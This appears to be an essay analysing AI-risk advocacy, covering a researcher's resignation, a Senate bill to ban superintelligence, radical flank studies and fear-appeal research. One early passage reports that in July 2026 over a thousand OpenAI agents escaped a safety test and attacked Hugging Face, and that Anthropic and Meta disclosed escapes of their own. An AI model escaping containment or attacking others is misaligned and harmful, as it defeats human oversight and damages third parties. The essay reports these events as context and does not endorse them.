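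Senator Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon's resignation, so he can't have been reacting to it. In August he had already threatened AI executives with legislation to pause development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). He did use the resignation to promote the bill, as Common Dreams reported at the time. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when he and Greg Casar unveiled its text on 23 September. But it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

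Politicians were thus saying much more than they were prepared to do. The day after Coxon's posts, a policy analyst quoted by Common Dreams complained that the Senate commerce committee had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that people on the left and right were calling for rules but hardly agreed on what the rules should be.

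### Other reasons the warning reached Congress

Several AI escapes had become public before Coxon posted anything. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a safety test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed escapes of their own. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts that the public learned how large the OpenAI attack had been only in late August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned.

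Politicians referred to these events directly. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, the two lawmakers justify their bill by citing the escapes and the companies' admissions that they do not fully control their systems. They do not mention MIRI or its book. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans Rozen lists as responding that week, wrote to OpenAI to ask about the attack on Hugging Face.

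Congress had also worried about AI's growing abilities before the escapes. In June the White House acted against two Anthropic models over their usefulness for cyberattacks, and Anthropic suspended access to both. *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that members of both parties said they saw an opening for legislation.

Lichtenberg favours the backlash against data centres as an explanation. Opposition became a majority in polls in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. A politician who criticises AI companies in those conditions is taking a popular side, whatever the criticism. But the backlash had been building for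 months, so it cannot explain why the response came in the second week of September.

Ramkumar emphasised who was giving the warning. Coxon was leaving the industry and had little to gain from exaggerating, which matters because opponents often accuse AI companies of hyping the danger to sell their products or shape the rules. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though Axios notes that he still held equity in OpenAI. Kuran and Sunstein explain that when a chemical industry spokesman says a dump is safe, listeners discount the claim because he has a stake in the answer. Listeners give more weight to a warning from someone who gives up money to make it. Coxon's colleagues then agreed with him in public when they could have distanced themselves.

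The earlier resignations help to narrow things down a little.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher resigned from a leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in print | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority opposed to data centres | No | Just emerging | Yes |
| Summer 2026 escapes known | No | No | Yes |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | 1 million in two days, later over 7 million | 169 million in five days |

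A resignation was not enough, even with the book already in print. The table doesn't separate the effect of the backlash from that of the escapes, because both came between Sharma and Coxon.

A letter from July 2026 is a more useful comparison. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. By then most people opposed data centres, and news of an OpenAI escape was public. Coxon was one person, and many of the signatories were more senior than he was, yet Congress responded more broadly to him, according to Rozen.

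Coxon's success is the best evidence in this episode for speaking plainly. Soares thinks politicians find softened requests hard to take seriously, and the signatories made one when they asked for a mechanism to pace development. Coxon said "it could kill us all." But he had other advantages over the signatories. He resigned, he posted after the full scale of the attack on Hugging Face was known, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned only the day before that the world was unprepared, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His success also can't show that expressing certainty helps, since he didn't express any.

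### What the earlier campaign could have contributed

Sanders and Cruz both point to sources other than MIRI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that Sanders cited the Center for AI Safety's statement at a panel he held in the spring of 2026, where the panellists also discussed Hinton's odds of 10% to 20%. In the summer of 2025, before the book came out, Sanders had already spoken about people losing control of AI. According to *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*, from the entertainment site Creepy Catalog, Cruz said on television that Coxon's warning reminded him of Elon Musk telling him in March 2025 that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone. All of these sources described a risk or gave a probability.

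Politicians may not know, or may not want to say, where they got an idea. Yudkowsky had been making the argument for two decades, and the people who signed the statement or quoted odds to senators may have taken parts of it from him or from people he influenced. I think this influence is probably MIRI's largest contribution, but it came from the argument, and his refusal to hedge may have had little to do with it.

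The campaign may also have influenced politicians in ways that are hard to trace. Soares and his colleagues had been briefing congressional offices since 2023, so some of the staff who read Coxon's posts would already have known what superintelligence meant and why people feared it. MIRI had also spent years calling for an international halt, so politicians looking for a demand to make already had one available. Like MIRI's proposal, the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright and seek agreements to prevent it abroad. But other groups had also called for a ban, and the resemblance alone does not show who influenced whom.

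Researchers could use records from congressional offices to test whether MIRI's briefings made members more willing to talk about superintelligence. MIRI knows which offices it briefed and when. If members from those offices were talking about superintelligence before July 2026, and similar members without a briefing were not, the briefings probably made a difference. But curious members are more likely to accept a meeting, which would bias the comparison. A campaign could avoid this by briefing willing offices in a random order and comparing those already briefed with those still waiting.

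Repeated anonymous surveys of members and their staff would help distinguish hidden beliefs from new ones. If private concern was already high in the spring and only public statements increased in September, Coxon made it safer to speak. If private concern rose too, he or the events of the summer changed minds. Comparisons between countries could help show whether the backlash against data centres was necessary. Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister in Britain responded to Coxon by calling for a treaty on superintelligence. Similar reactions in places with little opposition to data centres would suggest that the backlash was not necessary.

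None of this would isolate the effect of certainty. To do that, researchers could randomly assign people to several weeks of messages saying that AI will kill everyone, messages saying that it could, or messages about something else. They could then show everyone a warning like Coxon's and ask which policies a politician could reasonably support. If the first two groups gave the same answers, repetition of the danger would explain any shift in what people considered reasonable, and campaigners could include a probability without weakening that effect.

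## The radical flank effect: how an extreme position changes support for moderates

An extreme campaign can change the prospects for regulation without persuading anyone, because it changes how moderates look by comparison. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named this the radical flank effect, first looked for it in the American civil rights movement. To test the common belief that Black radicals had done the movement more harm than good, he tracked donations to seven major civil rights organisations. His 1984 study found that moderates gained financially while radical action was at its height (Waging Nonviolence, 2022).

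He used the same test in a later book, counting money from outside the movement, including gifts from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations and corporations (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*). A donation is better evidence of support than a survey answer because it costs the donor money. But much else was happening in the 1960s, and donation records cannot show what people would have given without the radicals. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a group may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already winning attention and support (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*).

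Haines's case is also a limited guide to the AI debate. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he explains that a group counts as radical or moderate according to how legitimate its objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. The radicals of the 1960s alarmed many white donors on all three counts, so we cannot tell from their history which of the three mattered, or whether a group like MIRI, which is extreme only in its objective and rhetoric, would have the same effect.

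### Contrast and association

Moderates may look more sensible when people compare them with radicals, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or people may judge the whole movement by its radicals, so that moderates suffer from guilt by association. Both can happen at once, and a moderate campaigner cares about the balance:

change in support for moderates = contrast gain − association loss.

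Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 voters hear about a campaign for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, and all already know of a moderate group that wants compulsory safety tests. Six hundred of them can distinguish the two. Tests now sound modest to these voters, and 10% of them start supporting the moderate group, a gain of 60. The other 400 think of everyone who worries about AI as a doomer, and 20% of them stop supporting the moderate group, a loss of 80. Overall, the moderate group loses 20 supporters.

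Now suppose the moderates publicly disagree with the halt campaign, and 800 voters can tell the groups apart. At the same rates, the moderates gain 80 supporters and lose 40, for a net gain of 40. They would break even if two-thirds of the voters could tell the groups apart. The halt campaign acts the same way in both cases, and only the number of voters who can distinguish the groups changes. This gives opponents of regulation a reason to call both groups doomers, and gives moderates a reason to object.

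The equation covers only support for the moderate group. A campaigner may care more about support for a policy, such as safety standards, or for the broader cause of government action on AI risk. Each kind of support can change without the others. For example, a person might warm to Friends of the Earth after watching other activists block a motorway and still oppose a carbon tax.

### The experiments that separated agenda from tactics

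Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In each, participants read about one activist group and answered questions about it, then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The experimenters varied the first group's agenda and tactics independently so they could see how each affected support for the moderate group.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, was about animal rights. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. Its tactics were either holding marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. The group wanted either to phase out fossil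 fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| First group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
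| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The agenda had no statistically significant effect on support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public considers actions more reliable than agendas, which groups often word carefully to make themselves look good.

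MIRI, with its radical agenda and moderate tactics, belongs in the second row of the table. Support for the moderates was slightly higher there than in the first row, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. So the experiments offer no clear evidence that a group like MIRI helps moderates. They also offer no evidence that such a group harms moderates, which counts against the fear that an extreme demand alone reduces support for the rest of a movement.

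### How firm the finding about agendas is

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out an effect. If the four groups in the climate experiment were about equal in size, the difference between the first two rows could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5.5. That range includes a benefit as large as the one from radical tactics.

The radical tactics were also a stronger test than the radical agenda. Participants in the climate experiment rated the violent version of the group's tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful version, while the gap between the two agendas was only 26 points. If each point of perceived radicalism had the same effect for agendas as for tactics, the radical agenda should have raised support for moderates by about 2 points. The data are consistent with an increase of that size, so some of the apparent difference between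 tactics and agendas could come from the weaker test of agendas. A demand that people see as more extreme than ending fossil fuels within a year might raise support more.

The animal rights experiment contains one hint in that direction. The radical agenda made participants identify more with the moderate group, although it did not significantly raise their support for it. In the climate experiment, which was larger and used better measures, the radical agenda had no significant effect on anything participants said about the moderates.

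Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to real campaigns. The experiments always compared a radical group with another moderate group, so they cannot show whether moderates would be better off without any radicals. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge probably made them more likely to contrast the two. A voter who hears that AI will kill everyone and encounters a safety bill six months later may remember only that its supporters talk about the end of the world.

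Even under those favourable conditions, there were signs that association with the radicals hurt the moderates. In the climate experiment, radical tactics led participants to think that other people supported the moderate group more, and this accounted for a gain of roughly 7 points in their own support. Since the total gain was less than 4, something else must have taken about 3 points away. Simpson and colleagues interpret this loss as a partial tendency to judge the moderates by the radicals. They are cautious because participants who liked a group may have assumed that others liked it too.

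In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The extreme demand therefore reduced the group's support about twice as much as lawbreaking did, and it raised support for the moderates little or not at all. MIRI might accept such a loss of support because it wants the halt for its own sake.

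### Do the gains for moderates hold up?

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent test of the effect, run before Simpson and colleagues had published. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. The larger group was always peaceful, while the smaller one was peaceful in some versions and violent in others.

In the first study, with 485 people in Britain, the groups were protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. The violent group harassed people who would not sign its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a 7-point scale when the other group was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation. The second study, with 455 people, used a campaign against fracking in the United States. The gain there was only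 0.16 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. It appeared mainly among people who already cared about the environment, though the difference between them and the other participants was not statistically significant.

A small replication did not reproduce the large British result. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the study with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, effectively zero. A sample of that size would probably have detected a gain of half a standard deviation, but it could easily miss the smaller gain that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the original ones and lived in a different country.

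In a French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) showed a representative sample of 8,001 people a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared their answers with those of a control group. They found no evidence that the extreme actions raised support for a more moderate climate group. This result is harder to set aside because the sample is more than twice the size of those of Simpson, Dasch and Kane combined.

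*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British group, spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Studying a real campaign is a great advantage over using an invented article. But people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and those who noticed it may have been following climate news more closely that fortnight and warming to environmental charities for other reasons.

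A gain of this kind may also fade. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. They examined how that attitude changed after coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. They found clear effects over a 30-day window but no lasting gain for the moderates over longer periods. Among commenters at a left-leaning newspaper, support for Fridays for Future grew more slowly with heavy coverage of Last Generation than with coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

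In the short term, for every ten recent articles about Last Generation, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at the left-leaning newspaper and fell by 5% at the right-leaning one. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, and nearly all of these comments came from two newspapers, so the percentages are weak evidence about Germans in general. Simpson and colleagues found no such split between Republicans and Democrats. But if the German pattern held for AI in the US, where concern about extinction has been rising only among liberals, a radical campaign could raise support for moderates in the party that already leans their way and lower it in the other, which would not help a bill that needs votes from both.

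Together, these studies make a small, short-lived gain for moderates plausible and a large one unlikely. They provide almost no evidence on how an extreme demand affects support for moderates, which is the question that matters most for MIRI. Dasch and colleagues made their violent group radical only in its methods, and the French, British and German studies all concerned disruptive protest. None of them compared an extreme demand with a mild one, so the finding that a radical agenda brings moderates no clear benefit still rests on the two experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

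### Support for the policy and the cause

Radical tactics can make moderates more popular without increasing support for their policies. In both of the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics made people like the moderate group a little more but left support for the wider cause unchanged, whether the question was about eating less meat or about climate policy.

Other researchers have found drops in support. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Fuller and colleagues found that extreme actions in France lowered both willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more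 extreme actions.

Yet two other studies found that disruptive protests hurt opinion of the activists involved but not of the wider movement. For *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave 1,698 people in Germany a report of climate activists demonstrating either in a park beside the transport ministry or on the road next to it. Moving the protest onto the road cut approval of the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, but did not change support for the activists' demands or feelings about Fridays for Future. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from Nylund and colleagues, who studied 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists responsible, but not measurably against the wider climate movement.

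The French sample was by far the largest, so it could detect losses too small to show up in the others. The German one was a convenience sample that leaned left, and its readers had been hearing about Last Generation for more than a year. Almost a quarter of those who read about the demonstration in the park wrongly recalled the activists blocking a street. One more newspaper report may not change opinions so firm that people misremember what they have just read. Anyone testing AI messages on congressional staff who made up their minds about doomers years ago would face the same problem.

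The research on disruptive tactics is discouraging for a campaign that wants a law. The best-supported benefit is to the moderate group's reputation, while the effect on the policy ranges from none to negative. MIRI avoids whatever losses come from lawbreaking, but it would also forgo any benefits.

### When moderates distance themselves

In the worked example, moderates gained support once more people could tell them apart from the radicals. *They're going too far* reports an experiment that tested something very close to this on 1,407 adults in Austria, representative of the country by age, gender and region. Support for a moderate climate group was higher when a radical group was present, but only if the moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The benefit disappeared if they endorsed those actions. Participants saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less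 radical, identified with them more, and supported them more as a result.

How clearly the public distinguishes the radical and moderate factions may explain some of the disagreement between the other studies. Ostarek and colleagues suggest that a positive effect may depend on this distinction, which was easy to make with Friends of the Earth, a charity that long predates Just Stop Oil. But it cannot explain all of the disagreement. Dasch and colleagues told their American participants, but not their British ones, that the two groups had split over tactics, yet the moderates gained more in Britain.

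AI moderates can easily distance themselves from MIRI's certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can say so, add that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident, and ask for safety tests. Many moderates hold exactly that view, so they would be sincere.

But distancing carries a risk for AI moderates that it doesn't carry for climate groups. A climate moderate can condemn vandalism without weakening the case for cutting emissions, because vandalism has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. AI moderates, however, disagree with MIRI partly about the facts. If a moderate carelessly tells a senator that the book is wrong about extinction, opponents will quote the remark for years as evidence that even safety advocates think the danger is nonsense. The moderate group may gain supporters while belief in the danger that justifies its bill declines. It would be safer to reject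 the certainty of extinction and restate the risk at the same time.

The shared premise can also discredit moderates by association. A listener who finds "everyone dies" absurd may come to dismiss the idea that AI might kill anyone. That would weaken the case for a moderate's bill that rests on catastrophic risk, even if the listener clearly distinguishes the two groups. The risk is much smaller for a campaigner who wants to protect children from chatbots.

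Opponents can counter moderates' efforts to distance themselves from radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect radicals to help moderates less, and perhaps hurt them, if hostile politicians or media persuade the public that the two are one group. Neither of their experiments tested this. Critics of SB 1047 tried this tactic when they tied the bill to "Doomer billionaires".

### Is an extreme prediction an agenda or a tactic?

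MIRI's tactics look conventional if "tactics" means only street actions. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts "inflammatory rhetoric" as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. Haines treats rhetoric as a source of radicalism separate from tactics. On either view, placing MIRI in the second row of the table may leave out the rhetoric that people notice most in its campaign.

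It is debatable whether the book's language is inflammatory. Telling people that they are going to die is alarming, but it is different from insulting an opponent. Calling AI developers evil, as one commenter urged Soares to do, would be much more clearly inflammatory. If extreme wording affects support in the same way as extreme tactics, the research would predict that MIRI loses support and moderates possibly gain a little. If it works more like an extreme agenda, moderates should expect little change either way. Simpson and colleagues' results cannot be used to tell which is correct, because the groups they invented made extreme demands but no comparable predictions of death.

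A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can help or hurt moderates but that harm becomes more likely once there is violence. In 2026, a person threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If the public came to see such acts as the work of the movement, its radical wing would no longer look conventional.

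The review seems to conflict with the experiments, since Simpson and Dasch both used violent groups and both found gains for moderates. The most likely reason is that their participants read a clear description of a separate peaceful group immediately after reading about the violent one, which people who see a riot on the news don't get. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which an unexpected riot during protests in Barcelona lowered support for the movement, and another in which the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

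### Who counts as radical about AI

Whether a position counts as radical depends on the audience. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals lost the group a large share of its support. The demand for a ban on superintelligence has no such record of losing support, and a large majority agreed with a ban in the Data for Progress poll. If voters do not find a ban extreme, it is unlikely to make safety tests look moderate by comparison or to discredit them by association.

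Contrast seems most likely to help AI moderates in Congress, where a ban is unlikely to pass and a narrower bill, like the one Senator Cruz has been working on, may look cautious next to it. The experiments are also least informative about Congress, because all of them measured the public's reactions. Legislators know the groups better than survey participants do and have more reason to ask who is behind a bill. They also bargain, so a company that would otherwise fight a testing requirement might accept it to avoid a ban, even if nobody's opinion of the moderates changed.

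*Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on radical groups from Hamas to the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that radical flanks help a movement when they are weak. A weak flank makes the centre look moderate and lets it play good cop to the radicals' bad cop, while a strong flank damages the movement's credibility and muddles its message. By that argument, MIRI would help moderates most while a ban remained unlikely, and might start to hurt them if it came to speak for the whole movement. However, the paper's examples are groups that used extreme means. The good-cop tactic works only if the radicals can do something a company fears, so a ban with no chance of passing gives the company little reason to settle.

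An experiment adapting the design that Simpson and colleagues used could test the public side of this directly. Participants would read about an AI group that demands either a halt or safety tests, and that says superintelligence either will or could kill everyone. They would then read about a moderate group and rate the group, its bill and the danger. Some participants should read only about the moderate group, some should wait a few weeks before the second description, and some should see an opponent call both groups doomers. The last two conditions matter most because they give association the best chance to outweigh contrast.

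### The reverse worry, that moderates help the companies

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, worries about the reverse effect, a "reasonable moderate effect" in which moderates make continued AI development look responsible. If respected safety advocates ask companies only to test their models and publish their plans, and the companies agree, the public may conclude that sensible people are managing the risk. Anyone still calling for a halt would then look unreasonable. For someone who accepts the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this is the more dangerous flank effect, because companies would build an AI that kills everyone, and they would have the approval of people who say they fear it.

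One experimental result lends this some support. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, support for the violent group was 2.70 on the 7-point scale when its partner was also violent but 1.91 when its partner was peaceful, although participants read the same description of what the group had done. The British study found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. So the presence of moderates can reduce support for radicals. But this group had rioted and vandalised a house, and a comparison with peaceful protesters draws attention to both. A group that only asks for more than moderates do may not lose support in the same way. Lermen is also concerned with how the companies look, which Dasch and colleagues did not measure.

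How much weight Lermen's worry deserves depends on what happens after a moderate law passes. A disclosure law might satisfy voters and weaken the political pressure needed for a halt. Or it might reveal accidents that companies would have kept quiet, and create an agency that could later enforce a halt. An inexpensive survey could help distinguish these possibilities by telling a random half of participants that California already requires companies to publish safety frameworks, then asking all participants whether they support a ban. If those told about the law were less supportive of a ban, Lermen would have evidence that moderate success reduces support for the radical demand.

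People who reply to Lermen argue that the two wings can work together. The radicals draw attention to the danger and make companies fear something worse, and the moderates turn that attention into a bill that can pass. The University of Hamburg similarly advises radical and moderate climate groups to emphasise the grievances they share. This is hard to reconcile with the Austrian experiment, in which moderates gained support only when they kept their distance from radicals.

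The two pieces of advice are compatible if moderates and radicals agree about the danger and argue openly about the remedy. A moderate could say that MIRI is right to be frightened but should not be certain, and that it is asking for more than the evidence yet supports. MIRI could reply that a testing law is welcome but nowhere near enough. Both would be saying what they believe, and listeners could easily tell their positions apart. For Lermen, it is essential that MIRI say the law is not enough, because a moderate law is most likely to make the companies look responsible when nobody is left saying that it falls short.

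## Fear, and whether people believe something can be done

A listener who hears MIRI call a testing law inadequate and moderates call a worldwide halt unrealistic may believe both and conclude that nothing will help. Psychologists who study fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat, have long thought that whether a frightened person acts or avoids the subject depends on whether they believe anything will help. Most of their experiments concern dangers such as smoking, cancer and HIV, where a remedy exists and one person can use it. The research is harder to apply to AI because a treaty requires governments to act.

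### Witte's model and the treaty

The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they pay little attention to the rest of the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

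A frightened listener who answers yes to both questions acts against the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Witte called this danger control. A frightened listener who thinks nothing would work still wants the fear to stop, so they deal with the feeling and do nothing about the danger. Witte called this fear control. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises a 1953 study in which Janis and Feshbach described forms this can take. People stopped paying attention, became hostile to whoever was warning them, or later forgot the message or played down the threat.

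*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a threat of the highest possible severity and, for anyone who accepts the argument, the highest susceptibility, since nobody is exempt. Its remedy also has higher response efficacy than the title suggests, because if superintelligence built by present methods would certainly kill everyone, stopping everyone from building it would remove that danger completely. But the same certainty makes milder responses such as safety tests look useless.

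The harder question for the listener is whether anyone will adopt the remedy. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the United States, China and the other necessary countries will sign a treaty, and a 50% chance that a signed treaty will hold. Then even a remedy that would work perfectly has only a 5% chance of saving them, and writing to a senator would barely change that. Health researchers seldom need to separate whether a remedy works from whether anyone will supply it, because a remedy such as a vaccine is already available at the clinic.

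Fear could improve a treaty's chances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that cooperation becomes easier as governments come to see losing control of AI as more harmful. Unlike a tetanus vaccine, which works equally well however worried people are, a ban on superintelligence might become attainable if people worried enough. If that is right, a campaigner can honestly tell an audience that taking the danger seriously is part of the remedy. The paper also concedes that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

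### What fear appeals achieve on average

Fear appeals generally work, but their effect is small. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people, and compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

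The average effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the remedy would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. The results count against the strong version of the theory, that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them less likely to do what the message asks. They support a weaker version, that offering a remedy makes the message more effective.

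Results from single experiments vary much more than the averages. In one experiment included in those averages, by Wong and Cappella, a threatening message about smoking had an effect of 0.81 on intentions when it came with strong assurances and no effect when it came with weak ones. In another, a message about tetanus worked about equally well with and without an assurance. Individual fear appeals can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased belief in a false link between vaccines and autism.

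Witte and a colleague pointed out in 2000 that when a message omits the remedy, people rely on what they already believe about it. Most people who read about tetanus already think vaccines work, but few people have any reason to expect the United States and China to agree on a ban. Failing to explain how a treaty could come about would therefore probably hurt an AI campaign more than a similar omission hurts a vaccination campaign.

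Telling people that a remedy works seems to matter more than telling them that they can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately in 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. The average effect was 0.35 for messages that said the remedy works and 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made no clear difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). These figures suggest that a campaign for a treaty should say more about why a treaty would work than about how easy it is to write to Congress.

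That advice is less certain than the numbers make it seem. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of assurance independently, so the result depends largely on comparisons between studies. About 80% of the messages concerned health, and people who already know how to get a vaccination gain little from hearing that they can, whereas a citizen with no idea how to influence a treaty might gain a great deal from similar assurance. Messages about the environment, the topic in the collection closest to AI policy, had an average effect of 0.06, the lowest of any topic. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category, so this comparison is also uncertain.

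There is less evidence on how fear changes what people do than on how it changes what they say. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no significant effect when it was low, as Witte's model predicts. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear had more effect on attitudes than on intentions. The only study in the review that measured behaviour found that a fear appeal did not change how many people got vaccinated against tetanus. The weak evidence on behaviour matters for AI because worry about AI is already widespread.

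None of these reviews compared "will" with "could". The closest evidence comes from 21 samples in which researchers used at least three levels of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues used these to compare the most frightening message with a moderately frightening one. The difference in effect was −0.05, effectively zero, though the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24. Beyond a certain point, more fear seems to add nothing. A warning that AI could kill everyone may already be past that point. If so, any extra fear from changing "could" to "will" would do little for the campaign.

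### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because one person's effort barely affects the outcome and governments have to cooperate. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used what they called "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

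Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. Finally, they could work through up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The doom-and-gloom messages raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other exercise, but they reduced the number of trees. They also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to about 65 on a 100-point scale).

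The fall in tree planting is hard to interpret. The exercises that reduced it were also the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, but doom and gloom was not one of them. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, participants judged response efficacy sensibly, since eight trees will not stop climate change, and someone who declines to plant them might still vote for a carbon tax.

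The drop in policy support is more worrying for AI campaigners. The average participant rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100, whereas only about a quarter of American voters think extinction from AI is likely. The typical voter is therefore probably more like the experiment's less convinced participants, the people whom doom and gloom put off. If the same pattern holds for AI, a frightening post could spread widely among people who agree with it while reducing support among people who don't. But the two questions measure different things, and climate sceptics have had decades to harden their views, while many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction have hardly thought about it.

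Strong feelings about the climate often don't lead to action, even when the message is more personal. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested such letters on parents in the United States, and they aroused emotion but did not make the parents more likely to act. Asking people to write a letter themselves may work better. In the 63-country experiment, the exercise that raised policy support most had participants write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. It raised support by only 2.6 points, but it worked on people at nearly every level of belief.

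### Roniger's experiment on AI

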